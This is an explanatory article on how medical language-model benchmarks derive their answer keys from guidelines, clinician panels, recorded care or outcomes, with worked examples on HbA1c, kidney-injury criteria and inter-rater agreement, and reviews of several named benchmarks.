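# Guideline-Derived Labels and Clinician Adjudication in Evaluating Medical Language Models

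## What a medical benchmark compares a model's answer with

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of test cases for a language model, an AI system that replies to text with text. Each case describes a patient and asks a question, such as what the diagnosis is, how urgently the patient needs care, or which drug should come next. The benchmark's makers decide in advance which answers count as correct, and these answers form the answer key. In the simplest design, a model's score is the share of its answers that match the key.

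In many medical benchmarks, the answer key comes from a published guideline or a diagnostic threshold, and no clinician reviews the individual cases. A score of 85% on such a test means that the model matched the key in 85 cases out of 100. It does not show that the model was right about 85 patients, because a guideline can fit some patients badly.

### Decision support, guidelines and thresholds

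Most of these tests concern clinical decision support. *Clinical decision support (CDS)*, a page from the US government's eCQI Resource Center, defines this as health information technology that helps care teams make better decisions. Older forms include alerts, reminders and ready-made sets of orders for a given condition. A second federal page, *The Basics*, includes patients as well as clinicians among the users. Under that wider definition, a chatbot that advises members of the public whether to go to an emergency department is also decision support.

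A clinical practice guideline recommends how to care for patients with a given condition. The standard definition comes from the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), which describes guidelines as statements with recommendations intended to optimise care, informed by a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. Specialty societies, disease advocacy groups, government-backed task forces, health plans and commercial companies write guidelines, and the quality varies widely. In one set of practice bulletins from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, good and consistent scientific evidence supported only 29% of the recommendations. The Institute of Medicine also held that guidelines should help clinicians and patients make decisions rather than dictate one approach for everybody.

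Many guideline panels grade their recommendations with a system called GRADE. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* explains that the panel rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and separately rates the recommendation as strong or conditional (also called weak). *The British Society of Gastroenterology/UK-PBC primary biliary cholangitis treatment and management guidelines* describes a strong recommendation as one that most informed patients would choose to follow. With a weak recommendation, patients' choices will vary with their values, so more than one decision can be sound. An answer key that lists only the recommended action leaves out that information.

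A diagnostic threshold is a cut-off on a measurement. For diabetes the usual measurement is HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin that has glucose attached to it, which reflects blood glucose over roughly the previous two to three months. Merck Manuals' *Diagnostic Criteria for Diabetes Mellitus and Prediabetes* puts diabetes at 6.5% or more and prediabetes at 5.7% to 6.4%. Clinicians need two abnormal results to diagnose diabetes unless the patient has unmistakable signs of high blood glucose. One reason for the 6.5% threshold is that the risk of diabetic eye disease increases above it, according to the German-language guidance *Diabetes mellitus* (2026). But the same guidance describes the relation between HbA1c and later diabetes as continuous, so an answer key built on the threshold puts two nearly identical patients, at 6.4% and 6.5%, in different categories.

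### Four sources of an answer key

Benchmark makers can derive the reference answer, called a guideline-derived label, by rewriting a guideline's recommendation or threshold as an explicit rule and applying it to each case. For example, in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted recommendations from guidelines, generated a conversation between patient and doctor around each one, and tested whether models would follow the recommendation.

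Benchmark makers can ask a panel of clinicians to judge each case. The clinicians usually judge independently, then settle on an adjudicated label by vote or discussion. Benchmark makers can also look up what the treating clinician did. For example, when MTSamples, a dataset of clinical notes, is used as a benchmark, the model reads the opening of a note and writes a treatment plan, which evaluators compare with a later part of the same note.

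The remaining source is what later happened to the patient, which evaluators seldom use. In *Position*, a paper on the neglect of treatment outcomes in medical AI, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) reviewed 789 published evaluations nominally about treatment and found that 702 took their correct answers from guidelines or human opinion. The 789 came from a larger set of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, in which Kaul and Khurshid found only 16 reusable treatment benchmarks built on real outcomes.

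An invented test case describes a 44-year-old woman who sees her doctor about tiredness. Her HbA1c was 6.6% on one test and 6.7% a month later. Her blood count shows the pattern of iron-deficiency anaemia. The test question is whether she has diabetes, prediabetes or normal glucose, or whether her status cannot yet be determined.

The answer under the guideline rule is diabetes because both readings are above 6.5%. A score against this label measures whether a model applies the published criterion to the recorded numbers.

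A panel of three clinicians reads the whole file and notices the anaemia. *Iron Deficiency, Iron Deficiency Anemia, and HbA1c Levels in Nondiabetic Adults* notes that HbA1c depends on how long red blood cells live as well as on glucose. Iron deficiency can raise the reading, but by how much is uncertain. *Interference of iron deficiency in glycated hemoglobin testing and its clinical implications* pooled four studies of latent iron deficiency, the milder state that precedes anaemia, and found readings 0.66 percentage points higher on average, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.32. A shift of that size could put this woman's reading above the diagnostic threshold, and repeating the test would not correct it. The panel answers that her status is undetermined and recommends treating the anaemia and measuring fasting glucose. The score here measures whether a model reaches the panel's conclusion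 from the same file.

The patient's own doctor, who had not yet seen her blood count, thought the readings borderline, knew that she did not want tablets, and recorded prediabetes with advice on diet. If that record is the label, a model scores well by predicting what one doctor did on one day, for reasons that may be missing from the case description. In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) rejected recorded treatments as an answer key because patient preference, drug availability, local protocols and the physician's experience influence them and lie outside the guideline.

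Iron tablets then correct the anaemia. Her HbA1c falls to 5.4%, and her fasting glucose stays normal for three years, so the outcome-based label is normal glucose. Comparing an answer with this label shows whether it held up over time, but only under the care she received. If her doctor had started a glucose-lowering drug at the first visit, later normal readings would have proved little, since nobody could also observe her untreated.

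A model that answers "diabetes" gets full marks under the rule and none under the other three sources. The guideline is only partly responsible for this difference. *Diabetes mellitus* lists anaemia among the factors that can make HbA1c inconsistent with measured glucose, so a careful reader of the full text could have reached the panel's answer, but the warning is lost when someone reduces the text to a number.

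In practice, guidelines and clinician judgment also mix. For *CancerGUIDE*, oncologists traced 121 lung cancer patients through the decision tree of a national guideline, judging what the guideline implied for each case. The sources can also mix unintentionally. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a benchmark whose grading criteria come entirely from clinicians, and could trace about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or a comparable authoritative document. Clinician authorship is therefore weak evidence that an answer key is independent of guidelines.

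### Reference standards, accuracy and agreement

Researchers studying diagnostic tests had to deal with imperfect answer keys long before language models existed. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting such studies, defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition in question. By its definition, a gold standard would be a reference standard free of error. A benchmark's answer key serves as its reference standard, though it may fall far short of the best available method.

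Three measures describe how a test performs against that standard. Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the proportion of people without the condition whom the test clears. Positive predictive value is the probability that a person whom the test flags has the condition.

Predictive values from a benchmark do not carry over to a clinic with a different mix of patients. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients, of whom 100 need emergency care. It flags 90 of those 100, a sensitivity of 90%, and clears 810 of the other 900, a specificity of 90%. Half of the 180 patients it flags need emergency care, so its positive predictive value is 50%. If only 10 of the 1,000 needed emergency care, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 8%. In a benchmark where half the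 cases are emergencies, the value would be 90%.

Sensitivity and specificity carry over better from one setting to another, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes. Bossuyt and colleagues are more cautious, writing that neither is a fixed property of a test and that estimates of both can vary with how the reference standard is defined. For example, if a model answers that the woman with anaemia does not have diabetes, the threshold rule counts the answer as a missed case, which lowers the model's sensitivity. The outcome label counts the same answer as correctly ruling out diabetes, which raises its specificity.

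When two clinicians label the same cases, evaluators need to know how far they agree, and the raw percentage flatters them because some agreement would occur by luck. Kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the general form:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Suppose two clinicians sort cases into urgent and not urgent and agree on 80% of them. If each had decided by tossing a fair coin, their expected agreement would have been 50%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, which means their agreement exceeded chance by 30 percentage points out of a possible 50.

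Chance agreement can be well above or below 50%, which can change kappa considerably. Two clinicians who each call 5% of cases urgent, at random, would agree on 90.5% of cases, nearly always on "not urgent". If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is only about 0.16. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on hospital records, the clinicians who reviewed a sample of verdicts agreed on 80% of them with a kappa of 0.69, which implies chance agreement of only about 35%. Chance agreement tends to be lower when raters choose among more than two verdicts.

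Raters can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Kaul and Khurshid show this with HealthBench, in which GPT-4.1 grades other models' answers against criteria from clinicians. For 5,105 judgements about factual accuracy, the available labels came from GPT-4.1 and two clinicians, and GPT-4.1 agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid calculated that, given this pattern of agreement, GPT-4.1 could have been right in as few as 66.2% of the judgements or in all of them.

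### Why evaluators choose guideline labels, and why others object

Guideline-derived labels take less clinician time than case-by-case adjudication, so they allow much larger evaluations. The *CancerGUIDE* labels took 13 oncologists more than 130 hours for 121 patients, or over an hour per patient. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which presents a cancer benchmark of 2,005 items, estimated that a full review would take each oncologist about 67 hours at two minutes an item, and used a sample of 225 instead. Tan and colleagues drew 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines across 24 specialties and collected 514,480 responses from eight models. At two minutes per response, a single clinician would need about 17,000 hours to grade them. Tan and colleagues call manual grading prohibitively costly, and they used a language model as the grader and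 had 56 clinicians check the process. Guideline labels are also repeatable, because a fixed rule gives the same label for the same data every time, while two clinicians may differ. They can also be traced to their sources. Each entry in Tan and colleagues' collection records the publisher, date, strength of recommendation and level of evidence, and *CliniCARE-Bench* tags every decision rule as coming from a named guideline or policy, from established clinical knowledge, or from its developers' own operational choice.

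Kaul and Khurshid argue that guidelines, though convenient, are the wrong target because they set generic professional standards and do not describe the best treatment for a given person. People write guidelines for other people to read, so the decision trees stay simple and leave out unusual circumstances. Guidelines also go out of date between editions, because each revision means convening many experts. Following a guideline may protect a doctor against a malpractice claim, but departing from one does not in itself indicate malpractice, so Kaul and Khurshid conclude that an answer grounded in a guideline can be "merely defensible rather than accurate". The Institute of Medicine had already noted that many guidelines do not address or apply to a significant number of patients, including people with several conditions at once, and that different organisations often issue conflicting recommendations.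 Doctors often depart from guidelines, and the large studies that Kaul and Khurshid cite put real-world concordance with them at around 55% to 60%. That figure supports their argument less than it seems to, since they accept that outdated training and lack of knowledge explain some of the gap, and a concordance rate does not distinguish those lapses from departures that helped the patient. They also distrust clinicians' opinions as ground truth about treatment, so they would not simply replace guidelines with panels. They want evaluators to test models against the results of randomised experiments and, where there are none, against patient records held back from training.

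## How a published guideline is turned into an answer key

Guidelines are written as prose for clinicians, and a program cannot mark answers against prose. Benchmark makers first have to operationalise the text, which means rewriting it as explicit rules that apply to recorded data. They choose a guideline and an edition, extract the recommendations, and write each one as a rule. They then find or invent patients, compute a label for each patient using the rules, and score the model's answers against the labels. This process involves many decisions that the guideline does not settle.

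Some of these decisions are about what to leave out. For CPGBench, the collection of 32,155 recommendations mentioned above, Tan and colleagues gathered 6,115 documents, used GPT-4o to filter out consensus statements and position papers, and kept only guidelines published since 2015. In *MedGUIDE*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) took decision trees from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a US body that publishes cancer guidelines, and dropped every tree with a loop or an ambiguous end point. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, which introduces the MEGA-CDP benchmark, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead kept guidelines written as text and dropped those that consist mainly of flowcharts. Exclusions like these make conversion easier, but they may remove the recommendations that clinicians find hardest to apply.

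Developers must also choose between computing labels for patients in real records and starting with a label and having a language model write a patient case to fit it. Chen and colleagues prompted a model to write a case that leads to a single determined outcome and contains all the information needed to reach it. Real patients often lack a measurement that the rule requires, or fit two rules, and a model given those instructions will seldom produce such a patient.

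### The KDIGO creatinine criterion, worked through

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, so a rising blood level suggests that they are failing. The 2012 guideline from KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes), an international guideline organisation, gives three criteria, any one of which is enough for the diagnosis:

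- creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours;
- creatinine rises to at least 1.5 times its baseline, and clinicians know or presume that this happened within the previous seven days;
- urine output stays below 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour for six hours.

*CodeClinic* (Ossowski, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on intensive care records, gives the 0.3 mg/dL rise in creatinine as its example of an explicit threshold. The rule looks easy to program. The code would compare each creatinine value with every earlier value from the preceding 48 hours and label the patient positive if any rise is 0.3 mg/dL or more.

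Two invented patients each have a creatinine of 0.90 mg/dL on Monday at 08:00. On Tuesday at 20:00, 36 hours later, Patient A's is 1.20 and Patient B's is 1.19. Neither reaches 1.35, which is 1.5 times the Monday value, so the labels depend on the absolute rise. Patient A's rise of 0.30 is labeled acute kidney injury, and Patient B's rise of 0.29 is not. A model that gives both patients the same diagnosis is therefore marked wrong on one of them, although a difference of 0.01 is well within the variation between repeated measurements.

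Even Patient A's label depends on how the programmer writes the code. In the binary arithmetic that most programs use, 1.2 minus 0.9 gives 0.29999999999999993. A program that compares this difference with 0.3 reports no kidney injury. The programmer has to round the result first, and nothing in a clinical guideline would suggest doing so.

Choosing the baseline causes more trouble. Suppose a third patient arrives in hospital with a creatinine of 1.40. She has had no test in the past week, but her family doctor recorded 0.90 five months ago. If the programmer uses that value as the baseline and presumes the rise is recent, the ratio is 1.56 and she has acute kidney injury. Using her first hospital value instead gives a ratio of 1.0, and she does not. The programmer could also use the lowest value during her stay, or an estimate from her age and sex. All four are defensible readings of "baseline",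 and they can produce different labels for the same file.

The 48-hour window also needs a precise definition. If Patient A's second test is on Wednesday at 10:00, 50 hours have passed and the label is negative under the strict rule. A program that stores only dates counts two days and gives a positive label. The programmer must choose whether to use the time when a nurse drew the blood or when the laboratory reported the result, and must decide how long a label lasts. In Ossowski and colleagues' instructions to models, the worst stage of kidney injury so far continues to count, so a patient whose creatinine has recovered keeps the earlier stage, but low urine output counts only within a short moving window.

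Urine output is often missing because staff on an ordinary ward seldom measure it hourly in a patient without a catheter. Suppose Patient B passed 30 mL an hour for six hours. That is 0.375 mL per kilogram per hour, which meets the urine criterion whatever the creatinine. If nobody measured it, the programmer can assume it was normal, exclude the patient, or add an "undetermined" label. Assuming normal output gives every patient a label, but it treats a missing measurement as evidence of health. Ossowski and colleagues tell models that an empty entry in a patient's running history means nobody has assessed that organ system, and that they must not read it as a negative finding. Yet the study's labels record each finding only as active or inactive, with no option for "unknown".

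Two benchmarks that both cite KDIGO can therefore label the same patient differently. To interpret a score, a reader needs the code that assigns the labels as well as the name of the guideline.

### Six ways to build the test

Current benchmarks combine these choices in different ways. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) uses a complete set of fictional hospital records instead of patient data. It is a useful comparison because its labels come from medical exam material rather than published guidelines.

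| Benchmark | Test cases | Source of the label | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGUIDE (Li and colleagues) | 7,747 generated patients from 55 cancer decision trees | End point of a path through the tree | Multiple choice |
| MEGA-CDP (Chen and colleagues) | 7,458 generated patients from 440 guidelines | Steps and end point of a path | Language model compares steps; accuracy of final decision |
| CPGBench (Tan and colleagues) | 32,155 generated conversations | One extracted recommendation per conversation | Language model as judge |
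| CodeClinic (Ossowski and colleagues) | 2,000 real intensive care stays; 56,700 questions about real records | Program run on the hospital database | Match with computed labels; 1% tolerance on question answers |
| Synthetic Hospital (Park and colleagues) | 1,268 fictional patients | Program run on facts from exam questions | Mostly overlap with lists of diagnoses or findings |
| CancerGUIDE (Unell and colleagues) | 121 real patients | Oncologists trace the guideline | Exact treatment match; overlap of steps |

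A decision tree starts with a question about the patient, and each answer leads to another question or to a recommendation. For MedGUIDE, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o list every route from the start of a tree to a final recommendation, checked the routes by hand, and had several language models write patient cases to fit them. This produced 16,000 questions, each with all the final recommendations in its tree as answer options. Six experts rated 500 of the questions, and a model trained on their ratings scored the other 15,500 for clinical quality, while other language models scored the writing. To stay in the benchmark, a question needed more than 2 out of 5 on each of ten criteria and an average above 3. One criterion was the clinical accuracy of the correct answer, so a question could stay in with a rating of 3 out of 5 for accuracy.

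The example item that Li and colleagues print has a more obvious fault, which is that a model can answer it without knowing the guideline. The item describes a man with relapsed leukaemia and asks for the next step in consolidation therapy. The correct option is arsenic trioxide consolidation, and the description already includes the plan to give six cycles of arsenic trioxide.

Of the 25 models tested on MedGUIDE, GPT-4.1 did best, and all the models specialised for medicine did poorly. Models ranked in a similar order on MedGUIDE and on a test of medical knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means an identical order). The match with a test of following instructions was weaker (0.71). Li and colleagues conclude that MedGUIDE draws on both abilities. That is plausible, but stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so correlations of this size are weak evidence that the benchmark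 measures any particular skill.

MEGA-CDP also scores the route. GPT-5.2 converted 2,274 guidelines into trees with 42,353 paths and wrote a patient for each path. In a check of the material from 500 guidelines, Chen and colleagues found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the paths and fewer than 1% of the patient descriptions. The model under test receives the guideline together with the case and must list its steps. A second language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, rates how well each listed step matches each reference step, on a scale that converts to 0 to 1. The cost of pairing two steps is 1 minus that rating. A method called dynamic time warping then finds the cheapest way to line up the two sequences without changing their order, and the score is the average cost per pair:

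PCC = (1/K) × Σ D(i, j)

PCC stands for pathway consistency cost, and a lower value is better. K is the number of pairs in the best alignment, and D(i, j) is the cost of pairing reference step i with the model's step j. Suppose the reference steps are to confirm the creatinine rise, check the urine output and assign a stage, and the model omits the urine check. The model's two steps match their reference steps perfectly, so those pairs each have a cost of 0. The urine check must also be paired with one of those two model steps. If the judge rates that match at 0.25, its cost is 0.75, and the PCC is 0.75 / 3, or 25%.

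Models that followed the path closely did not always reach the correct decision. GPT-5.4 had the lowest penalty for departing from the path, 28%, but only 63% of its final decisions were correct. Qwen3-235B had a penalty of 41% and the highest accuracy, 76%. Chen and colleagues want to score the path a model takes because a decision can look correct and still be unsafe if the model skipped a step. But they accept that their paths do not cover every possible clinical workflow, and a clinician who checks the same facts in another order would be penalized.

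The models did much worse when they had to obtain the facts by questioning a simulated patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75% to 45% accuracy and still came first. GPT-5.4 fell from 63% to 24%, partly because it completed only 75% of the dialogues in the required format.

CPGBench tests models without showing them the guideline. In each generated conversation, a doctor applies one recommendation correctly. In one task, the model must identify that recommendation and name its source. For the adherence task, Tan and colleagues removed the doctor's answer and had the model continue the conversation. Models identified 71% to 90% of the recommendations but followed only 22% to 63%. DeepSeek-R1 identified the most, 90%, and followed 50%. GPT-5 followed the most, 63%. No model named the correct guideline title more than 30% of the time.

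The 56 clinicians who reviewed this process found nearly all the extracted information correct and more than 99% of the conversations suitable. Their agreement with the automatic judge ranged from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.84 across tasks. These results are good evidence that the key reproduces the guidelines faithfully, but weaker evidence that a model was wrong whenever it departed from the key. This is because guidelines from the nine countries and regions covered can conflict, and only one recommendation counts as correct in each conversation.

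CodeClinic uses MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from one Boston hospital. In its monitoring task, the model reviews a patient every four hours for two days, 13 times in total, and decides each time whether to escalate care. A program computes the labels from 25 findings, such as acute kidney injury or septic shock. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, making the right decision in 76% of reviews, but it was right in all 13 for only 34% of patients.

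That 76% looks less impressive given how the labels are distributed. The correct decision is "escalate" at 20,114 of the 26,000 checkpoints, so a program that always answered "escalate" would score 77%. The leading commercial models ran on a representative fifth of the stays, where the share may differ slightly. A fixed rule can produce labels this lopsided without anyone intending it, and readers can't detect the imbalance from the accuracy alone.

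In CodeClinic's other task, models answer factual questions by writing database queries. Accuracy was lower when the answer depended on more intermediate results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58% on values taken directly from the record and 41% on composite ones such as sepsis, which combines infection, the timing of antibiotics and an organ failure score. The benchmark's guideline summaries are another source of error. A language model wrote them from three to five articles per topic, while the labels come from separately written database code, so a model could follow its summary exactly and still give an answer that doesn't match the label. Ossowski and colleagues inspected the summaries by hand but acknowledge that they may differ from the clinical documents.

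Park and colleagues built synthetic patient records from 5,602 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. A language model extracted the diagnoses and findings, and a program mapped them to standard medical codes and combined compatible questions into patients with several hospital visits. A language model then wrote the history linking the visits. Because the diagnoses exist before the notes, gaps in a note cannot corrupt the labels, which can happen with real records. Ten physicians who tried to tell five of these records from five real ones were right 53% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

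The best model scored 0.73 at listing a patient's diagnoses, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises omissions and wrong additions and gives more weight to severe conditions. Seven physicians averaged 0.66 on a subset of 13 patients, with individual scores from 0.21 to 0.89. On summarising a record, models scored between 0.39 and 0.55 and the physicians averaged 0.05. This gap probably arises because the score rewards exhaustive listing, not because physicians are ten times worse at summarising a chart. The key for one sample patient lists 20 findings, and a physician writing a short summary for a colleague would leave most of them out.

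In CancerGUIDE, oncologists apply the guideline to real patients. The patient notes average about 55,000 characters, and the oncologists' answers covered 82 different paths through the guideline and 48 final treatments. At the $500 an hour that Unell and colleagues report, 130 hours of work would cost about $65,000. Two clinicians independently labelled 11 of the cases and agreed on seven. Two of the four disagreements were about whether the patient's past care had complied with the guideline, and Unell and colleagues dropped those cases. Another came from an assumption about the patient's history, and the last from an error in staging the tumour.

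The best models, o3 and GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, matched the oncologists' final treatment in 36% of cases. Scores on MedGUIDE and MEGA-CDP are roughly twice as high. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the long, real notes may well explain part of the gap.

Because expert labels are expensive, Unell and colleagues also tried six cheaper substitutes. Two used synthetic patients. The other four used real notes and counted a model's answer as correct if the model repeated it across ten runs or if several models agreed on it. The best substitute relied on a single model repeating the same treatment. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as the oncologists' labels did (a rank correlation of 0.88), with a typical error of 8 percentage points. But seven of the eight model configurations scored between 30% and 36% against the oncologists' labels, each with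 a standard error of about 4 points, so the ranking based on those labels was itself uncertain. The method also counts a wrong treatment as correct if the model gives it in all ten runs. For DeepSeek-R1, repeating a treatment had almost no relation to being right (a correlation of 0.13).

### What a perfect score would measure

When a rule produces the labels, each label is a function of the recorded inputs, y = f(x), where x is the patient's data and f is the rule. For the KDIGO criterion, x consists of timed creatinine values, the patient's weight and the urine measurements. A program that applies f to the correct x scores 100% even if the rule is clinically unsound, and no clinician can score higher. A language model loses marks if it does not know the rule, misreads the patient's data, or applies the rule incorrectly.

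A small model can learn to apply a rule almost perfectly. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on worked calculations of three intensive care scores and definitions. One was SAPS-II, which adds up points for age, vital signs and laboratory values to estimate the risk of death. The trained model derived the correct SAPS-II total from its component scores every time. A model almost nine times larger, with the rules and one worked example in its prompt, was correct 32% of the time. Staniek and colleagues point out that an ordinary rule engine applies fixed rules exactly, and they wanted to teach models the exceptions. All the models did worse when they had to forecast the next day's measurements before applying the rule.

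*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) separates reading the record from applying the rule. In the MedDEx system it describes, a language model reads the record and fills in a fixed list of facts. An ordinary program applies the guideline to those facts to reach a recommendation, and the language model then writes the answer. On MEGA-CDP, this raised agreement with the reference conclusion from 83% to 96% for Qwen3-8B and from 74% to 92% for Llama-3.1-8B. (The 83% is an average rating on a 0 to 100 scale and is not comparable with the 61% accuracy that Chen and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B.) The language model itself did not change, so a gain of 13 points on this benchmark can come entirely from having a program apply the rule.

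On MedGUIDE, the same change raised Qwen3-8B's score by about one point, from 68.8% to 69.7%. Lu and colleagues explain that the rules can leave several answer options open, and the model must then choose among them. A program's perfect score therefore depends on the rule leading to a single answer, which the benchmark's text does not always ensure.

A further experiment gave the program and the language model identical patient facts and cancer stages and asked each to choose which of nine guideline scenarios applied. The cases came from LungCURE, a benchmark of real lung cancer records that include the treating clinician's plan. The program matched the scenario in the clinician's plan in 79.9% of cases. The language model matched it in 59.5% with its best prompt, which included the guideline's entry rules word for word. Combining nine worked examples with step-by-step reasoning lowered the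 model's score to 35.4%. When related scenarios counted as the same, step-by-step reasoning brought the model level with the program at 94.2%, which means many of its errors were confusions between related scenarios.

The program fell short of 100% here because the reference now came from a keyword search of what a clinician had written, instead of from the rule. The 20% shortfall combines clinicians' departures from the guideline with mistakes in the extracted facts and in the keyword search, and the experiment cannot separate them.

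The program's choices also depend on the quality of the facts it receives. With facts extracted by a 7-billion-parameter model, it chose the clinician's scenario in 67% of cases. When Lu and colleagues replaced the structured facts with a free-text summary and the model's own prediction of the cancer stage, the figure fell to 25%. They evaluated only small models, and larger ones may follow written rules much more reliably. Indeed, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the program's rules.

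Knowing what a guideline recommends is no longer the main obstacle for strong models. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) tested ten models on Chinese-language material. On multiple-choice questions about guideline recommendations, every model answered at least 311 of 319 correctly. When the models received a real laboratory report with no stated clinical problem, their scores fell to between 0.18 and 0.45 out of 1. They were fairly good at picking out the relevant information (0.77 on average) but poor at stating which rule applied and citing a source for it (0.17). Zhao et al. note that the formats differ too much to attribute the drop to difficulty alone. Still, a benchmark that supplies the relevant facts and names the guideline leaves much of this reasoning untested.

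### When the guideline changes

Guideline panels revise their advice, but an answer key contains the old advice until its developers update it. CancerGUIDE uses the first 2025 version of the NCCN lung cancer guideline. The guidelines in MEGA-CDP date from 2020 to 2025, and those in CPGBench from 2015 to August 2025. A ten-year collection can contain two editions of the same guideline with different advice, and their labels will conflict unless the developers remove the older edition.

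The effect of an outdated answer key depends on whether the model is given the guideline. In MEGA-CDP it is, so the score still fairly measures how well the model follows the supplied text, but no longer measures whether its answers reflect current care. In CPGBench the model answers from memory, so a model trained after a revision may be marked wrong for giving the new recommendation.

Automation makes an answer key easier to rebuild. The cancer benchmark in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* uses NCCN guidelines as of March 2026, and its developers rerun the whole pipeline when NCCN updates them. Zhao and colleagues link every scoring criterion that makes a medical claim to a dated version of its source and to the supporting passage, so a maintainer can find the criteria affected by a revision. For CancerGUIDE, oncologists would have to trace the affected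 patients' paths through the guidelines again. Rebuilding a key also changes the test, so two models' scores are comparable only if both were tested on the same edition.

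## How panels of clinicians set the answer, and how far they agree

A panel of clinicians can label cases that a written rule cannot, such as when a measurement is missing or the patient has several conditions. But the label depends on who is on the panel, what information they see, and how the organisers combine their opinions.

In most panels, the organisers recruit clinicians with relevant expertise and give them all the same case file. Each clinician records an answer without seeing the others'. The organisers then take a majority vote, ask the clinicians to discuss the case until they agree, or pass disputed cases to someone more senior.

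### How a panel reaches a label

Psychiatry depends heavily on panels because it has few tests that can settle a disputed case. For *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) filmed three interviews of 24 to 33 minutes in which a trained actor played a patient with depression, mania or schizophrenia. Three senior psychiatrists watched each video alone and rated 100 symptoms from the AMDP system, a symptom list widely used in German-speaking countries. In the main analysis, each symptom was classed as absent, present or not assessable. The psychiatrists then met and discussed their ratings until they all agreed, which took about three hours per video.

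Another 108 clinicians, most of them still in training, rated the same videos, taking at most 15 minutes longer than the video itself. On average they matched the panel on 68% of symptoms, with individual clinicians ranging from 36% to 89%. Pairs of these clinicians gave the same rating about 65% of the time.

All three panellists had contributed to the current AMDP manual and train others to use it, so their labels reflect a very careful reading of that manual. The clinicians' most common answer differed from the panel's on 69 of the 300 ratings. In 44 of these, the panel had decided the interview gave too little information, while the clinicians rated the symptom absent or present. A panel of ordinary ward doctors would probably have labelled many of those items differently.

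It also matters whether the panel and the model see the same material. Here the panel watched videos, while the language models read transcripts. Nine of the symptoms, such as motor restlessness, depend on watching the patient. GPT-5.1 answered "not assessable" on 63% of these ratings, which is sensible given only the text. In the schizophrenia interview, it got none of the nine right, and excluding them raised its accuracy on that interview from 60% to 66%.

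Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, avoided this mismatch by giving panels and models the same records from a South African public hospital. Pairs of specialists labelled 300 cases. Each specialist reviewed the case alone, and the two then agreed on a diagnosis and wrote down their reasoning. They saw the hospital ward's diagnosis and a language model's diagnosis only afterwards, so neither could influence the label. But a panel of two has no majority to settle a disagreement, so the label then depends on which specialist persuades the other.

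Bassett and colleagues had a second panel rescore 30 of the model diagnoses. This panel saw the first panel's diagnosis and the model's, but not the patient record. The rank correlation between the two panels' scores was 0.40 for the main diagnosis and only 0.11 for the list of alternative diagnoses. The missing record may explain some of the disagreement, but the results suggest that clinicians can disagree about how close an answer is to the answer key even when the key is fixed.

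The other check used the 20 cases on which the panels and the models disagreed most. The most senior clinicians diagnosed these again, with access to both earlier answers. Measured against the senior diagnoses on a scale from 1 to 5, the original panels scored 2.57 and the best model, GPT-5.1, scored 3.29. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the panels, but the difference was clear for only two. Bassett and colleagues conclude that some of the models' apparent errors were errors by the panels. That is likely, but 20 cases chosen for extreme disagreement cannot show how often this happens in the other 280. The models' answers may also have swayed the senior clinicians, and a tie-breaker who had seen neither answer would have provided stronger evidence.

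An explicit guideline reduces disagreement but does not remove it. The European Society of Cardiology sorts patients into three categories of cardiovascular risk. Clinicians assign the category directly for patients with certain conditions, such as diabetes or chronic kidney disease. For most other patients aged 40 to 69, they calculate a ten-year risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, and compare it with a threshold for the patient's age. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) had three senior cardiologists apply this scheme independently to 30 invented patients. The cardiologists disagreed on the final category for three patients and settled those by discussion. The finished key gives one answer for every patient, including those three.

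Eight other physicians then classified the same patients. Ferreira Santos and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a two-category error four times as heavily as a one-category error. Individual physicians scored from 0.15 to 0.93 against the committee's key, and all their ratings together scored 0.52. When the researchers planned the cases, they expected half the patients to be in the lowest category, but the committee put only five of the 30 there.

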